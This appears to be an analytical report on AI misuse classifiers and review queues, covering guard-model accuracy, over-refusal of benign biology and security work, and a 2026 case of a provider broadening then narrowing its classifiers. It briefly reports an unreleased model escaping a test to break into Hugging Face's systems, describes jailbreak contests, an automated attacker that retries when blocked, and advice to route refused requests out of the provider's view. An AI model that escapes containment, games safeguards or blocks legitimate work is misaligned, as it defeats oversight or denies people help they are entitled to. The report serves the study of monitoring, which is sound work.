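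Searchers in laboratory experiments look for things they can recognise at a glance, such as a knife among shoes and sunglasses. Misuse reviewers see only cases that a classifier has already found suspicious, so the harmless ones tend to look like the harmful ones. Reviewers also have to judge intent. A security tester and a criminal may ask for the same code, and a reviewer can't tell them apart if the conversation contains no evidence of what they intend. The laboratory experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of each effect than of its size.

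### Alarm fatigue in security centres

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's networks for attacks, are a closer match. Their alerts come from automated detectors, most are harmless, and analysts have to work out what someone was trying to do. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, about 79,000 a day.

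Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Of those surveyed, 12 agreed that most intrusion detectors produce an overwhelming number of alerts and 4 disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate for one centre. The interviews suggested that most of the false positives were "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly flagged the activity it was built to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. If an AI company widened a misuse category to include dual-use work, it would create many alerts of this kind.

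Several analysts complained about detection rules written loosely to catch a wide range of attacks. One said nobody had time to review the alerts from a rule that fired constantly. Another described a customer that apparently sold drop-leaf tables and set off an alarm with every sale, because "drop table" is also a command attackers use to delete data. The centre couldn't switch the rule off because it also detected real attacks.

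Alahmadi and colleagues open with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool had found the attackers' software and raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. As with the Tumbler Ridge account, the detector worked and the failure came afterwards. The paper suggests that staff may have distrusted the tool, but it does not establish that earlier false alarms were the reason.

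The link between many false alarms and missed attacks is weaker than the phrase "alarm fatigue" implies. Alahmadi and colleagues recorded what analysts thought of their alerts but did not measure how many attacks the analysts missed. They also cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, in which analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Some interviewees at centres that monitor other companies' networks said analysts pass on too many alarms because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines.

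In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from that centre and asked which ones indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification, so a supervisor who read their notes would have trouble telling a sound dismissal from a lucky one. The result shows that trained people can sort real alarms fairly well in a study session, but not how well they do at the end of a shift with hundreds of alerts still waiting.

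### Why waiting times rise sharply

Even reviewers who never tire or make mistakes can reach an alert too late. Suppose one person reviews all alerts in the order they arrive and takes five minutes on average, the rate of 12 an hour that Erbacher used. If alerts arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

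average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. Alerts sometimes arrive in bunches, and the reviewer clears these during quiet periods. As u approaches 1, the quiet periods disappear and each bunch delays everything behind it. The table also shows how many alerts would wait more than four hours.

| Time busy | Alerts per hour | Average wait | Share waiting over 4 hours |
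|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 5 minutes | almost none |
| 80% | 9.6 | 20 minutes | less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 10.8 | 45 minutes | 0.7% |
| 95% | 11.4 | 1 hour 35 minutes | 9% |
| 99% | 11.9 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 61% |

If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a new category that adds 19% more alerts makes the average wait almost five times as long. Adding another 4% keeps the reviewer busy 99% of the time and makes the wait five times as long again. These are long-run averages, and at 99% the queue would take months to reach them. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

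In every row of the table, the reviewer eventually reads every alert, so the only harm is the delay. An eight-hour wait hardly matters for spam, but it would make an alert useless if a user plans to attack someone that evening, or if an AI agent collects passwords and sends them to an attacker in the same session.

Above 100% of capacity, the average wait keeps growing. A team that can read 5,000 alerts a day but receives 5,500 falls behind by 500 each day. After ten days, a new alert waits a full day to be read. The team then has to add reviewers, discard alerts or stop reading them in order. Reading severe alerts first keeps their wait short, and some companies could use an AI model to pick them out.

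Larger teams can run closer to capacity without long waits. If ten reviewers share one queue and are each busy 95% of the time, the average wait is about 8 minutes, compared with 95 minutes for one reviewer working alone, because each new alert goes to whoever is free first. To reduce the dual-target cost, Stroud, Menneer and Cave suggest that two screeners could search each bag, each looking for a different kind of threat. If an AI company similarly divided its ten reviewers into ten specialists with separate queues, their judgment might improve, but the average wait would return to 95 minutes. To cut it back to 8 minutes, the company would have to send each specialist fewer alerts, so that they were busy only about 62% of the time.

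## Does covering more categories make the classifier itself less accurate?

The calculations so far have treated each detector's recall and false positive rate as fixed. If adding fraud and harassment made a classifier worse at recognising weapons requests, some severe threats would never reach a reviewer. A company can specialise its classifiers as well as its reviewers, by training a separate model for each misuse category instead of one model for the whole list.

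To isolate this effect, researchers would have to add categories while keeping the model, the test set and the training examples for the original categories the same, then see how recall and false positives on the original categories changed. None of the published evaluations below does all of this. In the closest one, some models lost a little accuracy when they applied many rules at once, while others lost none. Accuracy seems to depend more on how a developer defines each category than on the number of categories.

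### How breadth could make a classifier worse

As explained earlier, a noisy new category can force developers to raise a threshold that all categories share. Separate thresholds avoid this, but they require a separate score for each category. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guard models (classifiers that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs) that label content safe, controversial or unsafe instead of giving it a score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a rival product, objects that developers can only treat all controversial content as safe or all of it as unsafe. This is slightly overstated, because Qwen3Guard also names a category of harm, so a developer could block controversial content about weapons and allow other controversial content.

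Vague definitions are harder to fix. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested guards with 4 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One category was "harmful advice", which the developers had widened from specialised advice to any harm that takes the form of advice. Every model did badly on it, with recall near 14% and an F1 score of about 0.20. F1 combines precision and recall into a score that is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either is low.

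The paper attributes the failure to the definition because models of such different sizes failed in the same way. Some of the advice the definition covers overlaps with other categories, such as fraud, and much of the rest looks like ordinary advice. The paper recommends restoring the narrow definition and moving advice about a crime into the category for that crime. When the models misjudged harmful text, they usually called it safe rather than putting it in the wrong harmful category, so a company couldn't catch these cases by ignoring the category labels and flagging everything the models called harmful.

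Rare categories also give a classifier few examples to learn from. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's first guard model, which covered six categories. The dataset, a quarter of which was set aside for testing, had 3,915 labelled prompts about planning crimes but only 166 about weapons and 89 about self-harm. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.93 for criminal planning and 0.80 for weapons.

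The shortage of examples doesn't explain all the differences. Self-harm had the fewest prompts and scored 0.84, while sexual content had 283 and scored only 0.69. The test set probably contained about 22 self-harm prompts, so that score is very uncertain. The Qwen team found that their model had trouble recognising copyright violations and attributed this to the category's rarity.

Adding a common category leaves the number of weapons examples unchanged but makes them a smaller share of the training data. This mix can affect a classifier's judgment. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, their model called some borderline cases safe that it had previously called unsafe. They didn't test whether adding examples of one kind of harm has a similar effect on how the model judges another.

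### How breadth could make it better

A classifier may learn things from one category that help with another, such as how people disguise a request or how an instruction differs from a news report. Inan and colleagues tested a version of this idea by further training both Llama Guard and the general model it was built from on ToxicChat, a collection of real user queries with its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training data to perform about as well as the general model did with all of it. Learning one taxonomy therefore made the next easier to learn, but the comparison did not measure whether Llama Guard remained as good at its original six categories.

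A longer list of categories can also improve the training data. Many developers now use language models to write their training examples, category by category. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that a broad instruction produces a few stereotyped examples, while narrow subcategories make the model cover more of the ways a harm can occur. Narrow subcategories also make it possible to write harmless near misses, which use the same vocabulary as a harmful request but differ in intent.

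A taxonomy can include labels for content the monitor should not flag. The three-level taxonomy in *Opir* (2026) has 996 labels, including safe categories such as defensive cybersecurity and general medical information. Adding such labels should reduce false positives, so a monitor with hundreds of labels can flag less than one with ten. Splitting "cybercrime" into 30 subcategories also does not broaden a monitor if together they cover the same requests.

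### Many rules in one prompt

A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the written policy, so a developer who changes the policy has to retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that instead read the policy along with the content and reason about whether the content breaks it. A developer can add a category by editing the policy, but this makes the policy longer and gives the model more rules to apply at once.

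OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports tests of both models with several policies in the same prompt. A model got credit for an item only if its labels were right for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, OpenAI's general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner 52.2%.

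These scores look poor partly because a model gets credit only when it judges every policy correctly. If a model judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 47% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies or the models' accuracy on one policy at a time, so the test cannot show whether covering more policies made them less accurate. The larger model's F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public test sets cannot show this either, because they come from different texts and a different measure.

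*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) made the missing comparison. Its benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with a policy written for it. At the simplest of three levels, a policy contains about 16 independent rules, and the conversation breaks five or six of them. Zhang and colleagues either gave a model the whole policy and asked which rules the conversation broke, or asked about each rule separately and combined the answers. The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set of broken rules at this level.

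| Model | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% |

Reading the whole policy made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model less accurate and hardly affected the smaller one. GPT-5.5, a general model, did better with the whole policy, perhaps because it could compare similar rules. It also refused to answer more often with the whole policy. Because the scores leave out refusals, its two results do not cover exactly the same conversations.

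The largest loss in the table, from 46.5% to 38.6%, is modest for any single rule. If errors on different rules were independent, the model's accuracy on each rule would have fallen from about 95% to about 94%.

Over all three levels, the gap for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model is much wider. On a more lenient measure that allows some mistakes, it averaged 23.6% with the whole policy and 52.4% with one rule at a time. Most of that difference comes from the harder levels, where some rules create exceptions to others. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time, they also gathered the related rules for the model in advance, so the wider gap reflects this help as well as the smaller number of rules.

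About half the rules at the simplest level were distractors, which concerned the topic of the conversation but did not apply to anything in it. Most models made the large majority of their errors on the other rules, often because they matched a keyword regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. This is some evidence that irrelevant rules do little to reduce accuracy. But each policy covered a single subject, such as privacy or fraud, so the experiment varied the number of rules more than the range of harms. A policy that combined privacy with biological weapons might give different results.

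In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested longer policies, with 1 to 100 rules. Their largest model judged whether an AI agent had broken its policy with 89.5% accuracy overall and 88.4% when the policy had more than 50 rules. They caution that the short and long policies were tested on different cases, so longer policies could still reduce accuracy despite the similar scores.

Removing a category from a monitor's policy does not reliably stop the monitor from flagging it. *LPG* (2026) tested this with cases that broke a policy, deleting the broken rules from the prompt and keeping the others, so that the correct answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was built to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%. It seems to have learned a fixed idea of harm in training,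 which it applied even when the prompt no longer contained the relevant rules. A company that deletes a category with many false alarms from such a model's instructions could still get most of the same alerts.

OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. A company could therefore use a dedicated classifier for a severe threat it understands well and a written policy for harms that are new or lack examples.

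### Scores change with the definition of harm

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets developers widen the definition of harm without changing the model. They count controversial content as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The table gives the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version on three sets of English prompts.

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
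| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |

The wider definition raises the score by 15 points on Aegis and lowers it by 12 to 14 on the other two. The model's judgments are identical in both columns. Aegis's labellers counted more borderline prompts as harmful than the other sets' labellers did, so each mode scores higher where its definition matches the labels. This comparison isolates the effect of a definition's width better than any other here, but it measures agreement with the labellers' policy and doesn't show which policy catches more severe threats.

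Labellers disagree less about responses than about questions. On seven sets of model responses, the two modes differed by 6 points on one and by less than 2 on the rest. The Qwen team suggests that some test sets treat a borderline question as acceptable because the chatbot may answer it safely, while others treat the question itself as the risk. There is less room for that disagreement once the chatbot has answered. A company that wants to cover a dual-use subject might therefore get more consistent judgments by checking its model's responses than by checking users' questions.

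The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt sets, using whichever mode scored higher on each. A company couldn't do this in practice, because it has to choose a mode before it knows which cases will arrive. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older competitor with a single setting.

Benchmarks also contain less disagreement than occurs in practice, because their creators often remove disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues dropped any case they reviewed in which an expert disagreed with the label or found the rule ambiguous. Widening a category mostly adds cases near its boundary, so a benchmark of clear cases tends to underestimate the errors that widening causes.

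A classifier trained on one definition may also fail on another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained one image classifier on the strictest of five policies and another on the loosest. One labelled everything safe under all the other policies, and the other lost much of its accuracy on the policies furthest from its own. Developers who widen or narrow what such a classifier covers need to retrain and retest it.

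### The Llama Guard versions

Meta's list of categories has grown from six to the 14 in Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation, which range from violent crimes to the abuse of tools that execute code. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's description of the third version, reports that this version outperformed the second in Meta's own tests, with much lower false positive rates. If breadth made guards much worse, we would expect later versions to raise more false alarms.

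Too much else changed for this to count as evidence that breadth is harmless. Meta moved to newer and larger base models, added languages and tool-use monitoring, and collected new training data. The new data included benign prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, which alone could explain the drop in false positives. The first version's published scores also can't be compared with later ones, because Inan and colleagues reported the area under a curve and later evaluations mostly report F1.

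The fourth version kept the third's 14 categories and grew from 8 billion to 12 billion parameters, yet it scored lower. In the Qwen team's tests, its average F1 score was 75.9 on English prompts, compared with 79.4 for the third version, and 67.5 on responses, compared with 70.7. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces another competing guard, reports a larger fall on a multilingual test, from 75.2 to 63.3. Scores can evidently differ by 3 to 12 points between versions with the same categories, so a difference of that size between versions with different categories would be weak evidence about the effect of breadth.

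### Specialised products and general models

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that general-purpose models detect misuse better than specialised safety products, which is evidence against the idea that narrow focus makes classifiers more accurate. Its benchmark, BELLS, was run in early 2025 with 990 direct questions, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful ones, and over 5,000 more made by disguising questions with jailbreaks. The questions covered 11 kinds of harm, from harassment to weapons of mass destruction.

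The general models outperformed the specialised products, even though they received only a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign, with no list of categories. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware. Some products flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe because it was written like a jailbreak.

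LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks or hidden instructions, so BELLS tested them partly on a task they were not built for. Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because it is designed to recognise harmful content and was tested only on direct questions. It still did worse than every general model, but the general models were far more capable. BELLS therefore shows that a strong model can handle a broad task better than a weak one, but not whether the same model would do better with fewer categories.

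Covering more categories also did not make detection consistent across them. No system detected more than 80% of harmful questions in all 11 categories. The overall BELLS score would not show which categories were weak, because it averages over them. Half of the score depends on false positives among harmless direct questions, and the other half on detecting direct and disguised harmful ones. The score excludes borderline questions, where a wide definition would reduce accuracy most.

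### A deliberately narrow classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical weapons only. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules describing restricted content, such as how to purify banned chemicals, and permitted content, such as school chemistry. They used a language model to generate training examples from these rules, then translated the examples, paraphrased them and disguised them with jailbreaks. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the answer as the model produced it.

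Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone refused 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts that differed from those in training, but with the classifiers added, the system blocked 95%. Sharma and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, using a plain instruction, step-by-step reasoning, or 32 examples. All three versions blocked fewer attacks and refused more ordinary conversations than the trained classifiers, which were built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

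This result is compatible with BELLS because the successful classifiers were general language models further trained on one subject, whereas most of the weak products in BELLS had little general ability.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for the two classifiers by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers could wrongly block at most 5% of single questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on WildChat's longer conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful.

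The researchers then ran the system on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The 0.38 figure is an average over all subjects, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. It counts all added refusals, including any that were correct, but requests for chemical weapons are so rare that nearly all 19 conversations were probably harmless.

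The same paper contains a rough test of breadth. With a wider constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate with the narrower one. On 10 million conversations a day, that would mean roughly 174,000 wrongly blocked instead of 38,000. The paper does not present this as a controlled comparison, and the two constitutions may differ in more than their range. The extra blocks could also all be harmless questions about the new subjects, such as biology, which would not necessarily mean the classifier had become worse at recognising nerve agents.

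Other design choices changed the false-positive rate more than adding categories did. An early prototype had rules for the same four kinds of weapons but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, because the researchers had set it to be as hard to defeat as possible. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The later method, with more rules about permitted content, new thresholds and more varied training data, cut false positives to 1.74% and let through fewer of the attacks from that contest. Redesigning the classifiers reduced false positives by a factor of about 25, while extending them from chemical weapons to all four kinds raised false positives by a factor of less than five.

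### Why benchmarks overstate precision in live traffic

The Claude.ai sample is unusual because it reflects what users send, whereas in most benchmarks about half the cases are harmful. Feng and colleagues, for example, tested their largest model on 500 cases that broke the policy and 500 that did not. It flagged 411 of the first group and 16 of the second, so its precision was 96%.

Suppose a company used this model on a million conversations, of which 1,000 broke the policy, and the error rates stayed the same. The model would flag 822 of the violations but also about 32,000 harmless conversations, so its precision would be 2.5%.

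The error rates would probably change in live use, because benchmarks also contain harder harmless cases than live traffic does. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 5 percentage points of added false positives on OR-Bench, but the increase on ordinary traffic was 0.38 points. If the false positive rate of Feng and colleagues' model were likewise a tenth of its test rate in live use, its precision would be about 20%, much better than 2.5% but far below 96%.

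Most test sets are also too small to detect the changes that matter to a review team. BELLS has 330 harmless direct questions, and a classifier that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of nearly 1%. At a company with 10 million conversations a day, that could mean up to 90,000 false alerts daily, compared with 5,000 for the narrow monitor in the earlier example. To tell whether a new category has made its weapons detector worse, a company would need to test the detector before and after the change on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations, to measure false positives, and on a separate set of weapons requests large enough to measure recall.

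## What happened when Anthropic broadened and then narrowed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5?

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic widened the misuse categories on Claude Fable 5 and then narrowed them. Its announcements allow a rare before-and-after comparison on a widely used model, but they give much better data on harmless requests than on harmful ones.

### The June launch and the July addition

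Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it was no longer sure that this was enough. The new classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. They also covered a wide range of offensive hacking and attempts at distillation. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, share an underlying model and differ mainly in their safeguards.

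SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that, for cybersecurity, a probe of the model's internal activity screened the traffic and a classifier made the final decision on whatever the probe flagged. Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* reported that Anthropic had also covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, a policy it reversed within a day.

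At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure came from early data and combines every subject, so a virologist could see constant fallbacks even if a novelist saw almost none. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about outside testing of the model, reports fallback rates that varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a test of programming ability. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8.

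Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government placed export controls on it and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with an extra cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block a bypass reported by Amazon researchers. The classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

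Anthropic said the bypass had produced only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. If so, broadening the classifiers in July made the model worse for programmers and stopped very little dangerous use, though it may have helped get the export controls lifted.

### Why Anthropic started broad

Anthropic uses the safety margin to allow for its classifiers' mistakes. The company starts blocking well before requests become ambiguous, so a classifier still stops a harmful request that it scores somewhat too low, but it also stops many harmless ones.

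How wide the margin should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the damage if the model answers a harmful request, and c the cost of a needless fallback. Blocking is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × c

If H is a million times c, a company should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Anthropic's reasons fit this formula, though it does not present its decision as one. In biology, Anthropic thought H could be catastrophic because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a weapons developer abilities they could not get elsewhere. The fallback keeps c low because Anthropic considers an answer from Opus a far better experience than a refusal.

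Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and estimated that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It knew that blocking nearly all biology would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but accepted this so that users in other fields could have the model. Anthropic therefore used a wide category to make up for a classifier that could not yet tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. It was not arguing that a very wide category is the best way to catch weapons developers.

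### What the false positives cost users

The calculation depends on the estimate of c, and users' complaints suggest that a needless fallback can do more harm than one slightly worse answer. The day after the launch, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, who complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post.

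Other users found that harmless requests could stop a session mid-task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The biology blocks became a running joke, and even after Anthropic relaxed them in August, one observer quipped that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made. The problem was more serious for professional biologists, and Anthropic still advises them not to rely on Fable 5 for research or drug development.

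A single false positive can affect a whole conversation. After a switch to Opus, Anthropic's apps stay on Opus until the user changes back, and the original request, which is still in the conversation, can then trigger another switch. For developers who use the model through Anthropic's API, a flagged request stops unless they have set up an automatic fallback.

Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

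### When the blocked user is a defender

Blocking can also make other people worse at catching threats. *The safety penalty*, published on 26 August 2026 by Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, argues that restrictions on AI models slow down the teams that investigate cyberattacks. Its main example dates from July, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud-based model refused to help investigate, so the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

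Talos does not name the model that refused and mentions Fable only as an example of newer models with tighter restrictions. It gives no refusal rates, though it urges security teams to start measuring their own. The incident shows that a filter can obstruct a real investigation, but not how often this happens or whether Fable's classifiers would have done the same.

Anthropic classifies incident response, log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign, and would regard most blocks on such work as false positives. But the classifiers check both the user's messages and the files the model reads, and an investigator's files may contain a lot of an attacker's code.

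Investigators also need help with tasks that are closer to what Anthropic means to block. Cisco Talos, for instance, complains of models that won't explain a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 blocks exploit development, even though security professionals do it every day. A more accurate classifier would stop blocking log analysis, but it would still block exploit development for as long as the policy required it.

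Attackers can avoid the restrictions by running open models on their own machines. How much this matters depends on how far those models lag behind Fable. Cisco Talos thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a broad cyber category mainly slows defenders. Anthropic thinks Fable's underlying model could give attackers help they could not get elsewhere, in which case the category also keeps that help from them.

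Talos suggests that security teams automatically reroute refused requests to a less restricted model that they control. This would speed up investigations, but the AI company would not see the rerouted requests. If criminals did the same, the company could not track what they did after a refusal, however many categories its monitor had.

### Rewriting the rules instead of moving the threshold

On 6 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, rather than just raising the old classifier's threshold. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, and staff then retrained the classifier on the new rules.

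The invented scores below show why the choice of method matters. A higher score means the classifier rates a request as more dangerous, and it blocks any request that scores above 0.2.

| Request | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A patient asks what a lab result means | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A student asks how viruses enter cells | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A weapons developer poses as a vaccine researcher | 0.5 | 0.5 |
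| A pharmacologist wants to turn a toxin into a drug | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The old classifier blocks all four questions. Raising its threshold to 0.55 would allow the patient's question, but also the weapons developer's, and would still block the student's. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks questions, so the company can't allow the student's without also allowing every question that scored lower. The retrained classifier ranks the questions differently and, with the threshold still at 0.2, allows the patient's and student's questions and blocks the other two.

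The pharmacologist's request stays blocked because it is dual use. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. No classifier can separate that work from weapons research by its subject alone, so a company that wants to allow it has to know who is asking.

Retraining can also make a classifier miss threats it would have caught before. If a rule permits more questions about vaccines, a weapons developer can more easily pass as a vaccine researcher, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers already make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If the retrained classifier had scored the person posing as a vaccine researcher at 0.1, it would have missed that threat even with the threshold at 0.2.

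Anthropic may have both moved the blocking boundary and improved the classifier itself. Its diagram of the update shows the boundary closer to harmful requests, which leaves a smaller safety margin, and the company describes the classifier as better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. It does not say how much each change contributed.

In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so the new classifier diverts about 15 requests for every 100 that the launch classifier diverted. If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, at most about 15 of those 100 requests should have been diverted under the August rules. The launch classifier's precision in biology would then be about 15% at best.

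Users should also lose less when a request still falls back, since biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8. But the August classifier is still much broader than the weapons list on earlier models, and blocks most work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. The update therefore only allows a comparison between a very broad category and a fairly broad one, and can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the original list.

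### Cybersecurity in September and after

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives, while Axios reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because some interventions are not false positives. For example, blocking a professional who is testing a client's defences follows Anthropic's policy, so it counts as an intervention but not as a false positive.

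Axios also lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August improvement reported again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

Part of the drop in cybersecurity blocks came from a narrower definition of what to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic thinks mostly helps defenders. Looking for them in compiled programs, which is how software usually reaches customers, is still blocked because attackers often lack the source code. Since some requests that the Fable 5 policy meant to block are now allowed, the number of blocks would have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate.

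The classifier also triggers less often on work that the policy already allowed, such as secure coding, patching and incident response. To measure this, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Because the language model applied Anthropic's own policy, the test shows that the classifier follows the policy more closely, but it doesn't show whether the policy allows and blocks the right work.

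Cybersecurity remained the more difficult subject. Anthropic still tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates on security tasks. Its billing rules also reflect differences in the classifiers' accuracy. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block before any output appears, but not for those its cybersecurity classifiers block at that stage. It explains that the charged categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September.

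Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and that the company had recently expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos. Some professionals can therefore avoid the blocks without further changes to the classifiers.

### Did the narrower classifiers miss more threats?

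The 85% figure doesn't show whether the new biology classifier still catches the people it is meant to stop. Suppose the launch classifier diverted a million biology requests, 10 of them from weapons developers. If the new classifier diverted only 150,000 of those requests, the reduction would be 85% whether it caught all 10 of the weapons developers' requests or none of them.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no recall figure for either version. The launch classifier blocked almost everything it recognised as biology, so its recall on weapons requests was probably close to 100%, and a narrower one had little room to improve on that. "Generally" could mean that the new classifier misses one harmful request in a thousand or one in ten, which is a large difference for a company worried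 about a single catastrophe.

Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers on both jailbreak attempts and ordinary traffic. A similar test would run the June and August biology classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones. If the August classifier caught all of 300 varied requests, it would very probably catch more than 99% of similar requests.

The evidence is better for cybersecurity. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on harmful examples from every category it meant to block, and they reached the maximum score. This suggests that the narrowing did not open an obvious gap, but it doesn't rule out a small one, or gaps for kinds of attack that the test left out.

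Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model for each task, and could go back and try another approach whenever the classifiers blocked it. The tasks included building ransomware and stealing data, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5, although it blocked far less defensive work. This is the case's strongest evidence that a company can narrow a category without losing protection. But the underlying model also changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of the classifiers.

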